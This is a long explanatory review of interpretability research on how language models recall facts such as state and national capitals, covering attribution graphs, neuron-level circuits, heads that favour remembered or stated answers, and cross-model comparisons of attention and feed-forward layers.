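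The feed-forward layers were more stable, and most remained general. Around the time the model's accuracy passed 80%, many began to take part mainly in answers for particular relations. However, Hakimi and colleagues treated each feed-forward layer as one unit, which they acknowledge makes a layer more likely to appear general. A few neurons that favoured Ottawa over Canberra could have formed or disappeared without changing their layer's role.

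## Exchanging Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The prompt never names Texas, so the model has to work out the state first, unless it has memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California or China, it answered "Sacramento" or "Beijing" instead.

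### Features in place of neurons

A neuron in a feed-forward layer often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward layers with units called features, which are easier to label. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) reports that only about a hundred features are active at each token. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

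Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

imitated output at layer L = sum over features f in layers up to L of (activation of f) × (vector that f writes to layer L)

Training rewards a transcoder for accurately imitating a model's feed-forward layers and penalises it for having many active features. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer research model with their largest transcoder, the model's most likely next token stayed the same for only 50% of test prompts.

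To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the imitation with error nodes, which contain whatever the transcoder missed. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original model's run. The corrected network produces exactly the same output as the original model, and the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error nodes. An attribution graph shows all but the minor contributions.

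### The route from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues labelled the features by looking at the texts that activate them and the words they promote, then grouped related features by hand. The "Texas" group contains features for various contexts related to the state but not specific to Dallas or Austin. The "say a capital" group includes one feature that promotes many US state capitals and another that mostly promotes national capitals. In the "say Austin" group, one feature responds to landmarks in central Texas and promotes the word "Austin".

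In the graph, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, with some help from features for the word "state". Separately, features for the word "capital" activate the "say a capital" group. "Texas" and "say a capital" then raise the score of Austin, partly directly and partly through the "say Austin" features. The "Dallas" features also connect directly to "say Austin", so the model may combine the two-step route with a memorised link.

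The simplified diagrams do not show exact positions or layers, but word order narrows down the positions. Only the vectors at "Dallas" and "is" can contain information from "Dallas", so the "Texas" features must be active at one or both. Any feature that raises "Austin" through the output map alone must be active at "is".

A replication in an open model gives more detail about layer depth. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the same kind of question. They traced the model's own feed-forward neurons instead of transcoder features. Their method selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question, from which they picked 23 with informative descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups.

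| Group | Layers of the selected neurons (counting from 0) |
|---|---|
| Dallas | 0, 5 |
| Texas | 6, 21 |
| State | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21 |
| Capital | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| Say a capital | 17, 21, 23 |
| Say Austin | 30, 31 |

The neurons that promote capitals in general are in earlier layers than those that promote Austin, which are in the last two. This resembles Agarwal's finding in Llama-3-8B that, at the last position, the relation takes effect before the country does. The layer numbers are only a rough guide, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand. One of the "say Austin" neurons has the description "words ending in 'un'", so its role is less clear than the group's name suggests.

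### Suppressing one group at a time

An attribution graph describes the corrected imitation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's main steps in the model itself. They set one group of features at a time to −2 times its normal activation, which is a stronger intervention than removing the group. The figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* show the model's most likely next words.

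| Suppressed group | Most likely words | Probability of Austin |
|---|---|---|
| None | Austin (98%) | 98% |
| Dallas | Albany (34%), Sacramento (33%) | Not among the top words |
| Texas | No word above 11% | 6% |
| Capital | Texas (66%) | Not among the top words |
| Say a capital | Texas (76%) | 1% |
| State | Austin (91%) | 91% |

Without the information from "Dallas", Claude 3.5 Haiku still favours state capitals but no longer the right one. Suppressing "capital" or "say a capital" makes the model name the right state instead of its capital. The model thus seems to handle the kind of answer and the place partly separately, much as Pythia 2.8B does with its relation heads and subject heads.

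The "say a capital" features also help the model make a harder choice, between Austin and other cities in Texas. When the researchers suppressed these features, Houston's probability rose from about 0.1% or less to 3%, while Austin's was 1%. The logit of Austin minus that of Houston therefore fell from more than 6 to about −1. Part of this drop probably comes from the strength of the intervention, which pushes the model away from capitals instead of just removing its preference for them.

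When the "Texas" features were suppressed, the probability spread over words such as "located" and "not", and no other capital was among the top words. This is hard to explain if the features only determine which capital to name, because suppressing them should then have produced other capitals, as suppressing "Dallas" did. By contrast, Arora and colleagues got other state capitals when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

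### Inserting another place

Lindsey and colleagues then ran the prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" to identify the features for California. On the Dallas prompt, they set the "Texas" features to −2 times their normal activation and switched on the "California" features. They did the same with features from similar prompts about Savannah, Vancouver, Shanghai and Thessaloniki. The strengths in the table are multiples of a baseline activation.

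| Features inserted | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | +2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | +2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | +8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | +8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | +8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The prompt was still about the state containing Dallas, so only the inserted features can explain why the model output Sacramento instead of Austin. In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues had moved a general country-to-capital step from one prompt to another. Lindsey and colleagues left that step unchanged and moved the information about the location, which has to vary for the model to output different capitals.

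The three places outside the United States needed four times the strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into a computation about US states. An activation of eight times the baseline is a large disturbance. The results therefore show that later layers can turn "China" into "Beijing" in this experiment, but not that they use the same mechanism when someone asks about Shanghai.

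Even the California result does not show which layers perform the step from state to capital. The inserted features may already favour Sacramento somewhat, despite their general label. A cross-layer feature can also write to every later feed-forward layer, so its effect cannot be assigned to a single layer.

The examples in the paper are also successful cases rather than a random sample. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

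### What fixed attention leaves out

The graph cannot settle how much of the choice takes place in attention heads and how much in feed-forward layers. The reason lies in how the researchers calculate the contribution of one feature to another:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

The connection includes every path through attention heads, with their attention weights held fixed. In an example with invented numbers, a "Texas" feature at "Dallas" has an activation of 5, and a head at "is" gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.4. The head's matrix produces a vector from the feature, and this vector matches the input of a "say Austin" feature with a strength of 0.5. Through this head, the "Texas" feature contributes 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1 to the "say Austin" feature.

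Suppose the head would give "Dallas" a weight of only 0.1 if the prompt did not ask for a capital. The contribution would then fall to 0.25, so three quarters of the original contribution depends on the word "capital". The graph would still attribute the whole contribution to "Texas", because it holds the weight fixed at 0.4. This omission could be serious for capitals, because Niwa and colleagues found in four open models that the relation strongly affects which heads attend to the subject.

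The 0.5 is ambiguous, as were the path patching results for GPT-2 Medium. The head's matrix might turn "Texas" into "Austin", much as head L9H8 in GPT-2 Small can map some countries to their capitals. Or it might copy "Texas" unchanged, in which case the feed-forward layers would turn it into "Austin".

Error nodes also limit the graph because they have no incoming connections. If part of the score for Austin comes from an error node, the researchers cannot trace that part any further back. Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen report in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review by Anthropic and four other organisations, that error nodes often prevent researchers from tracing important steps. They also describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" of single prompts, which cannot directly show how a model stores facts in general. They mention an extension that accounts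 for attention, but no one had yet reproduced it on open models.

### Whether the Texas step is real

A transcoder can reproduce a model's outputs without using the same steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small artificial network whose correct computation is known. The transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour but replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. This can happen because an early feature can write directly to later layers, and the usual penalty on active features can favour such shortcuts.

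In the Dallas example, a possible transcoder bias towards removing intermediate steps casts more doubt on the direct connection from "Dallas" to "say Austin" than on the Texas step. The direct connection could be a memorised link, or the transcoder could have skipped a step that the model takes. Such a bias would not explain why "Texas" appears in the graph.

Experiments with other units also support the intermediate step. Arora and colleagues found it among the model's own neurons, which avoids the reconstruction error that comes from approximating them. Their calculation still holds the attention weights fixed, so it does not resolve the question about attention. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later automated the grouping of neurons and again recovered an interpretable circuit for state capitals in the same model.

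Anthropic (2025) released its tracing method as an open-source library, circuit-tracer, two months after the original paper. The library, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues describe in *Circuit-Tracer*, let other researchers test more than a few chosen prompts. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used it to trace 100 questions in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The intermediate step was a US state in half of the questions and a country in the other half. Each of their transcoders wrote to only one layer, so a feature could not skip layers in the way described above.

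An automated labelling system found features for the right state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs, and manual inspection found them in two more. Switching these features off lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling them raised it, even for questions the model had answered wrongly. This is a gentler test than reversing the features. But Patel and colleagues report only the probability of the right answer, and doubling the "Texas" features could raise the probabilities of both Austin and Houston.

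Arora and colleagues also tested a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On more than half of their 50 questions, changing its activation was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state, so the neuron helps to distinguish "Austin" from "Texas". They did not measure whether it affects the choice between Austin and Sacramento, and there is little reason to expect that it would, because it appears to promote capitals in general.

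### Every state exchanged for every other

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) reports the largest test of the exchange. The researchers built a graph for one city in each of the 50 US states, using Gemma-2-2B and a cross-layer transcoder, and tried all 2,450 exchanges between different states. For each exchange, they suppressed features from the original state's graph and amplified the corresponding ones from the new state's graph. An exchange succeeded if the model's continuation contained the first token of the new state's capital.

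They also measured how far the new capital's logit rose above the highest logit among competing state capitals. The table gives the average of the largest lead at any point in the continuation, so a positive lead does not mean the new capital would have been the next word.

| Features exchanged | Success | Average largest lead |
|---|---|---|
| State | 24.1% | 2.38 |
| Capital city | 19.8% | 0.63 |
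| State and capital city | 43.6% | 4.00 |
| State, capital city and the city in the prompt | 31.5% | 2.86 |
| Best combination for each pair, with adjusted strength | 72.8% | 6.15 |
| Random features, with adjusted strength | 0.7% | −1.23 |

The random features came from the same layers in the same numbers, so the labelled features clearly carry information that distinguishes one state's capital from another's. But the 72.8% depends on choosing the best combination and strength for each pair after seeing the results. Exchanging only the state features, as in the Californian example, succeeded in about a quarter of cases. That figure may understate the effect of state features, because those tests used a fixed amplification of 20, while most of the successful adjusted strengths were near 2.4 or 6.9.

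Birardi and Paulo let attention change during the exchanges, although it was fixed in the graphs that supplied the features. They think this mismatch explains some of the failures. Others occurred because the inserted features were not specific enough. When the researchers exchanged Vermont for Kansas, the model named a city in Kansas, but it was Hutchinson rather than the capital, Topeka.

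## When a rival city is already in the text

If the rival city is already in the text, attention heads can copy it, so it competes with the right answer. This happens when the prompt gives a false capital, or when a model lists several cities of one country, because each city already listed is a wrong answer for the next place. In both cases, attention in late layers strongly influences which city the model outputs. It can favour the right city by lowering the score of the one in the text, which it cannot do when the rival is absent.

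### London as the capital of Poland

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, told Pythia and GPT-2 models that the capital of Poland is London and then asked them for its capital. They made 62,992 such prompts by pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals. They counted a reply containing "Warsaw" as the remembered answer and one containing "London" as the answer stated in the prompt.

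They also counted how often each country and city appears in the Pile, the 210 million documents in Pythia's training data. The models gave a country's real capital more often when the country was common in the Pile. They were less likely to repeat the stated city if it was common, so they repeated Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, more readily than Beijing. Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, and this preference appeared first for the most common countries.

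The first effect has a natural explanation, since training data contains more facts about common countries. The second is less obvious, because one might expect a common city to be easier to produce. Perhaps a model that strongly associates Beijing with China is less likely to connect it with Poland, but the paper does not test this.

### Reversing a single head

Pythia 1.4B has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. To find heads that favour one of the two cities, Yu and colleagues applied direct logit attribution to the logit difference between the remembered and stated capitals. They used 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered with the remembered city and half with the stated one. They then multiplied the value vectors of the most promising heads by different factors and kept the heads that changed the most answers.

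One of these, head 7 in layer 15, favours the remembered capital, and the researchers call it a memory head. Another, in layer 19, favours the stated capital. Normally, Pythia 1.4B gave the remembered capital for 43% of all prompts and the stated one for 26%. When the researchers multiplied the memory head's value vectors by a negative number, the remembered share fell to 4% and the stated share rose to 86%. The influence of a country's frequency also disappeared.

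Shifting answers toward the remembered ones was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of remembered answers only to 50%. The researchers suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, because feed-forward layers also take part in recall.

The best factor in the main experiment was −0.7. If the head normally adds 3 points to Warsaw's lead over London, this factor makes it subtract 2.1, so the lead falls by 5.1 points. Switching the head off would lower the lead by only 3 points.

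The intervention also changed how the replies began. Only 13% of the original replies started by repeating "The capital of" and the country's name, but 91% did after the reversal. Of these, 92% went on to name the stated city, and they make up nearly all the replies that named it. Once the model has begun to repeat the false sentence, "London" is a likely continuation. The head may therefore influence whether the model copies a whole sentence as well as which capital it favours. Forcing the replies in both conditions to begin with the same words would separate these effects.

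The head's role also seems limited to geography. The researchers split its weight matrix into its main output directions and found groups of words such as "Italy" and "Naples" or "Greece" and "Athens". When they applied the same factor to this head on CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact, the shares of both remembered and stated answers fell and the model gave more invalid replies. A head in layer 11 had a similar effect on capitals, so head 7 in layer 15 is not the only one that can change the outcome, but the layer 11 head's weights were harder to interpret.

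*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) also describes separate memory and context heads in later layers, but this division may depend on the prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports on the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the answer stated in the prompt when one false sentence contradicted the model's memory. For two of the four, removal lowered that probability when a longer, coherent passage supported the false claim.

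### Heads that lower the stated answer

The logit difference between Warsaw and London does not show whether a head raises Warsaw's logit or lowers London's. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) examines the two competing logits separately. Its prompts have the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and they use 10,000 facts from CounterFact that the model completed correctly without the false first sentence. When that sentence was included, GPT-2 Small gave the false answer a higher probability than the correct one in 96% of cases.

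The logit lens showed the remembered answer mainly at the subject's tokens in the early layers, and the stated answer mainly at the position where the prompt names it. At the last position, both answers grew stronger through the network, and the stated answer began to pull ahead after the fifth of the 12 layers. Attention layers contributed more to its lead than feed-forward layers did, and layers 0 to 4 contributed almost nothing.

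Several heads in layers 9 and 10 copy the stated answer. One of them is L10H0, which Lv and colleagues found important for recalling capitals in the same model. They suggested that it strengthens whatever answer is already prominent, which fits its role here.

Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, account for about 70% of all attention heads' contributions against the stated answer. They attend to the stated answer and lower its logit by about 1 point each, rather than reading the remembered answer from the subject. Disabling both heads reduced the share of prompts on which the remembered answer won from 4.1% to 0.7%.

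They also multiplied these two heads' attention to the stated answer by five, leaving all other attention weights unchanged. The model then ranked the remembered answer above the stated one in 50% of cases. In Pythia-6.9B, doing the same with three heads raised this figure from 30% to 50%. They chose five because it gave the best result of the four factors they tried, so these figures show the heads' effect under favourable conditions.

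This is a much larger gain than Yu and colleagues achieved when they tried to promote the remembered capital. Ortu and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from their wider range of topics, the wording of the prompts or their more selective change to attention.

A head can lower London's score without using any information about Poland. If it changes only that score, Warsaw and Prague gain equally on London, and other components must still provide Warsaw's lead over Prague. The same head would presumably also lower Warsaw's score if the prompt had correctly named Warsaw as the capital, so it helps the right answer only when the city in the prompt is wrong.

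Ortu and colleagues also found that the remembered answer won more often when it was similar to the stated one. They divided their prompts into ten groups by how similar the two words are in Word2Vec, a separate model that represents words as vectors. In Pythia-6.9B, the remembered answer won almost 45% of cases in the most similar group.

One possible reason is that similar words tend to have similar output vectors. Anything that raises the model's score for London would then also raise its score for Warsaw. The gap between the scores would shrink, and small influences would more often determine which answer the model gives. This would move the remembered answer's share towards 50%, as happened in Pythia-6.9B. But the researchers did not test this explanation, and similarity in Word2Vec may not match similarity in the language model's own output vectors.

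### Model size and the wording of the question

In *Memory vs. Context* (September 2026), Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the experiment with false capitals on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. They estimated how common each country's name is from general word frequencies instead of counts from each model's training data, which are not public for most of these models.

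The table shows how often some of the models gave the remembered capital. Qwen3-14B-Base has had only general training on text, while Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3 14B Instruct have also had post-training, which includes training to follow instructions.

| Model | All countries | Rarest tenth of countries | Most common tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 5% | 9% | 6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 6% | 55% |
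| Pythia 160M | 3% | 5% | 2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 64% | 18% | 80% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 34% | 10% | 65% |
| Pythia 12B | 44% | 11% | 75% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 28% | 25% | 24% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12% | 11% | 9% |
| Ministral-3 14B Instruct | 89% | 63% | 93% |

Across all 31 models, larger ones tended to give the remembered capital more often (rank correlation 0.48), but the trend was uneven. Pythia 2.8B, the largest Pythia model that Yu and colleagues tested, gave the remembered capital more often than the two larger Pythia models did. Post-training had inconsistent effects, lowering the remembered share by 26 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and raising it by 22 in Ministral-3 14B Instruct.

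The frequency of the country had the expected effect in 17 of the 31 models, but none in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may also store facts about rare countries reliably. But in Qwen3-14B, the remembered share was so low that frequency could hardly affect it. Qwen3-14B-Base is better evidence, because it gave the remembered capital for 28% of prompts and still showed no effect of frequency.

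Despite these low shares, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of the capitals when the text contained no false sentence. The wording of the question can also reverse the result, so no single percentage describes how far a model relies on its memory over the text. Qwen3-14B gave the remembered city a higher probability than its rival in 0% of cases with the question-and-answer format, 71% with the unfinished sentence "The capital of Poland is", and 95% with "Of course" in front of that sentence.

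Some small models copy a city from the prompt almost regardless of whether the prompt calls it the capital. Pythia 160M preferred the stated city in 96% of cases when the prompt said it was the capital, and in 97% when the prompt said it was *not* the capital. For Pythia 12B, the negation lowered this rate from 51% to 9%. When the prompt contained the false sentence twice, every Pythia model preferred the stated city in 85 to 97% of cases. With the sentence appearing once, Pythia 2.8B preferred it in only 29%.

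Despite these differences in outcome, the remembered and stated capitals separated at a similar depth across model families. In every family, the logit lens showed a decisive gap between them only in the second half of the network, although earlier layers may already have contributed to it.

### Several cities of one country

A model that lists cities in China has to avoid repeating Beijing after naming it. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied lists of three answers, such as "Beijing", "Shanghai" and "Guangzhou", in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They analysed only lists in which all three answers were correct.

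| Task | Subjects tested | Correct lists, Llama | Correct lists, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities of a country | 168 | 122 | 116 |
| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 261 | 206 |
| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 1,285 | 965 |

The researchers applied the output map to each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs at the last position. On average across both models and all three tasks, attention in the middle layers mostly raised the score of the subject's name, such as "China". From the middle layers onwards, the feed-forward layers raised the scores of all three answers, including any that the model had already given. From around layer 28 of 32, both attention and feed-forward layers lowered the scores of answers already given. The final layers raised the answers' scores again, especially for those not yet given.

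To see how this settles the second place on the list, suppose the feed-forward layers add 6 points to Beijing and 5 to Shanghai, and late attention then subtracts 3 from Beijing (these numbers are invented). Shanghai now leads by 2 points, although the feed-forward layers added more to Beijing. As with the two heads in GPT-2 Small, attention helps one city by lowering the score of another that is already in the text.

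Around layer 25, attention also raised the answers themselves, as the feed-forward layers do. This effect was small on average but much clearer for cities than for songs or films. The difference may be partly because the researchers measured only the first token of each answer. The first token of "Shanghai" does much to identify the city, while "The", which begins *The Devil Wears Prada*, does little to identify one of Meryl Streep's films. These models may also have more heads that connect countries with their cities, like those in GPT-2 and Pythia. In either case, results for songs and films may understate attention's role in choosing cities.

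#### Tests of the sequence

Yan and Jia used causal tracing to find which parts of the prompt the next answer depends on. They added noise to either the subject or the earlier answers, then restored attention or feed-forward outputs. With either kind of noise, the best restorations raised the next answer's probability by about 55 percentage points or more. When the noise was on the subject, restoring feed-forward outputs helped most at the subject's tokens in the early layers and at the last position in the late layers, while restoring attention outputs helped most at the last position in the middle layers.

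Like other traces with noise, these do not show what helps the model choose between two Chinese cities. The researchers also examined what the model takes from each part of the prompt. For attention, they added up the contributions from chosen tokens and applied the output map to the sum, which they call Token Lens. For feed-forward layers, they blocked attention from the last position to those tokens in every layer and calculated

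effect of the tokens = logit from the normal feed-forward output − logit from the output after blocking

The effect on all three cities was positive when the country was the source, so the feed-forward layers use information from the country to promote its cities. When the source was an earlier answer, the late feed-forward layers suppressed that answer and promoted the ones still to come. "Beijing" in the text therefore makes another "Beijing" less likely. It also makes further cities more likely, perhaps because the model can reuse computation from the first answer.

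In the final layers, attention from the last position to itself also raised the answers, and it raised the answer due next the most. When the researchers blocked this attention, the feed-forward layers raised the answers more than usual, which resembles the backup behaviour of attention heads.

The experiment comes closer than most to the choice between Paris and Lyon, because all the answers belong to the same country. But here each city is a correct answer until the model has named it. The results explain how the model avoids repeating "Beijing" but not why it names Shanghai before Guangzhou, and they include no comparison with foreign cities such as Tokyo. Yan and Jia also used only one prompt format for each model and task. They acknowledge that their methods cannot clearly separate layers that recall an answer from layers that amplify one already present.

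### The subject's position when the answer can be copied

In ordinary recall, swapping the vector at a country's position usually changes the capital that the model names. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, October 2026) reports a different result for a fact stated in the prompt. Jumle used texts such as "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?" and let the model complete "Your dog's name is". A second version named the dog Rocky. Jumle copied vectors from the Pepper run into the Rocky run and measured how much of the change in the logit difference between the two names this recovered.

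Copying the vector at "dog" in the question recovered none of it at any layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B or Qwen3.5-2B. Copying the vector at the name's position recovered all of it until late in both networks. Recovery dropped sharply at layer 19 in Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, and dropped only in the last few layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Such a patch in an early layer amounts to editing the prompt, so the late drop is more informative. It suggests that in the second half of the network, the model still reads the name from its original position. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Jumle stopped the last position from attending to the name. This removed 59% of what the stated fact had added, but only when the block covered layers 23 to 27. Blocking attention to "dog" had no effect. The information that remained after blocking the name probably travelled through other tokens.

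Jumle tested only seven facts in two small models, and a model could not have learned any of those facts in training. The patch also cannot detect a signal at "dog" that directs the model to the right sentence, because both versions of the prompt ask about the dog and any such signal is identical in the two runs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes several such signals, including one based on where a statement comes in a series and one based on the name in the question. If a text gave false capitals for both Poland and Spain, the model would need a signal of this kind to find the one given for the country in the question.

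The subject's position also loses influence when the text supplies a fact the model already learned in training. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) reports that, without additional text, blocking attention to the subject greatly lowered the answer's probability in Llama-2 and Phi models. In *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), causal tracing on 1,209 facts showed a large effect at the last subject token in Llama-2 7B and Phi-2. The effect was substantially smaller when the prompt included retrieved text, meaning passages a search system adds to help the model answer.

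Copying could simply outweigh recall, or the text could weaken recall at the subject itself. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found evidence for the second possibility in three models that process both text and images: Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Ministral-3-8B. Their prompts contained a false statement about a person, building or artwork and then asked about it. They measured

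log P(remembered answer) − log P(stated answer)

which equals the logit difference if each answer is a single token.

When the researchers stopped the subject's tokens from attending to the false statement, the models shifted strongly towards the remembered answer. The shift largely disappeared when the researchers also fixed the feed-forward outputs at the subject at their values from the normal run. Attention to the false statement therefore seems to make the feed-forward layers add less of the remembered fact to the subject's vector.

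The effect depended on the subject appearing as text. When the prompt showed a picture of the subject, blocking attention to the false statement changed little, and the models often gave the remembered answer. When asked which country a building is in, Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered answer in 2% of cases if the prompt named the building and in 83% if it showed a picture. The researchers propose that the model takes longer to recognise a subject in a picture, so the false statement affects the subject's vector too late to prevent recall. The difference was small in the larger Gemma-3-27B, so the pattern does not hold for all models that process images.

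These results suggest that when a text gives London as Poland's capital, the position of "Poland" no longer has to supply the answer, because late attention can copy "London" from the text. The position can still help the model find the relevant statement, and the feed-forward layers there affect how strongly Warsaw competes with London. If the only mention of Poland comes before "London", the vector at "Poland" cannot contain information about the false capital, so the two cities can compete only at later positions.

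## Whether the results carry over to other models

The evidence that early feed-forward layers add facts to the subject's vector and late attention heads extract them comes mainly from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues tested the claim about early feed-forward layers in 17 models. They conclude that early attention contributes more than early feed-forward layers in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. But their tests gave conflicting results, and early attention may have a large effect partly because it joins the parts of the subject's name.

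### Seventeen models and three tests

The 17 models have between 124 million and 14 billion parameters. Five are GPT models (four sizes of GPT-2, and GPT-J), three are Llama models and five are Qwen2.5 models. The company DeepSeek made the other four by training three Qwen models and one Llama model on the output of its larger R1 model, so eight of the 17 are based on Qwen.

The researchers used 100 CounterFact prompts that the models completed correctly and concentrated on the last subject token. They ran three tests:

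- In the restoration test, they applied causal tracing to attention and feed-forward outputs.
- In the severing test, they restored the vector at the last subject token and froze the attention or feed-forward outputs there at their noised values, as in the original work on GPT-2 XL.
- In the knockout test, they used no noise. They set the attention or feed-forward outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and measured the share of top tokens related to the subject, a version of the attributes rate.

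None of these tests compares the right answer with a rival.

### Where the tests disagree

In the restoration test, early feed-forward layers had large effects in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, while early attention layers stood out in Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek's version of that model. The paper's appendix makes a more cautious claim about the Qwen family as a whole, that attention and feed-forward layers both contribute.

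Choe and colleagues also calculated how unevenly the effects are spread over a model's layers. If eᵢ is the effect of layer i and L is the number of layers, the Gini coefficient is

G = (sum over all pairs i, j of |eᵢ − eⱼ|) ÷ (2 L × sum of all eᵢ)

The Gini coefficient is zero if all layers have the same effect and approaches one if a single layer has all of it. In the Qwen-based models, attention's effect was highly concentrated in the fourth layer, which the researchers present as further evidence of attention's importance. But the coefficient doesn't measure how large the total effect is. For example, four attention layers with effects of 4, 0, 0 and 0 have a coefficient of 0.75, while four feed-forward layers with effects of 3 each have a coefficient of zero, although their total effect is three times as large.

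The severing test did not confirm the restoration result. The table shows how much of the restored vector's effect disappeared when the researchers severed the layers where the effects were most concentrated.

| Model | Attention severed | Feed-forward severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

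By this measure, feed-forward layers matter far more than attention in all four models, and attention matters most in GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues argue that severing fails to suppress attention because information can take another route when one is blocked, so they rely more on the knockout test. In that test, blocking early attention clearly reduced the number of related words in most Qwen models.

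The knockout results also have exceptions. Llama-3.2-3B depended mainly on early attention, although the restoration test had found no clear effect of attention there. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen depended on both kinds of layer, and its 7-billion-parameter version gave inconsistent results. In the restoration test, GPT-2 Large also showed a large effect of early attention, so the results do not completely separate Qwen from the other families.

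Other evidence suggests that feed-forward layers remain important in Qwen models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports an early attention effect in the Qwen model it traces, but one secondary to the feed-forward effect. Yona and colleagues sharply reduced Qwen2.5-7B's recall of facts about Barack Obama by reversing a single early feed-forward neuron.

### Joining the parts of a name

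"South Korea" and "North Korea" end in the same word, so the vector at "Korea" is almost the same for both before the first layer. Anything in that vector that later favours Seoul over Pyongyang must come from attention to the previous word. Restoring the attention outputs at "Korea" could therefore recover the correct capital even if the attention layers stored no facts about capitals and only copied the word "South".

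*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) proposed this kind of explanation for GPT-J. The paper introduces MEMIT, which extends ROME to thousands of edits at once. When the researchers traced 501 facts, the earliest attention layers again had a strong effect at the last subject token, unlike in GPT-2 XL. They thought this effect probably came from "recognizing and chunking" the name. Severing attention barely changed the effect of restored vectors, while severing feed-forward layers greatly reduced it, especially up to layer 8. They chose feed-forward layers 3 to 8 for their edits.

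Like Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPT-J thus shows a large effect of early attention in one test and almost none in the other. The design of the severing test can explain this difference. If an experimenter restores the vector at "Korea" after layer 2, the word "South" is still noised, so a later head that reads "South" brings back noise whether or not the experimenter freezes the head's output. Freezing attention then makes little difference, even in a model that needs attention to distinguish the two Koreas.

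The severing test is therefore a poor measure of what information attention brings from the rest of the name. An attention head could still turn "Eiffel" directly into "Paris" while moving information to "Tower". But the test suggests that feed-forward layers do most of the further processing at the last subject token once the vector there is complete.

The knockout results also fit this explanation. Without early attention, the vector at "Tower" contains nothing about "Eiffel", so words related to the Eiffel Tower should disappear no matter which layers store the facts. In Pythia 2.8B, disabling either of the first two attention layers destroyed recall of athletes' sports, even though most of the lookup happened in feed-forward layers 2 to 6.

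Busigin and Pinter (2026) give direct evidence in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* that models join word pieces in this way. They used activation patching to study how Llama2-7B processes English words that the tokenizer has split. In layer 1, attention brings a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the last piece's own vector. They found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes a similar early stage that joins whole words, such as a person's first name and surname.

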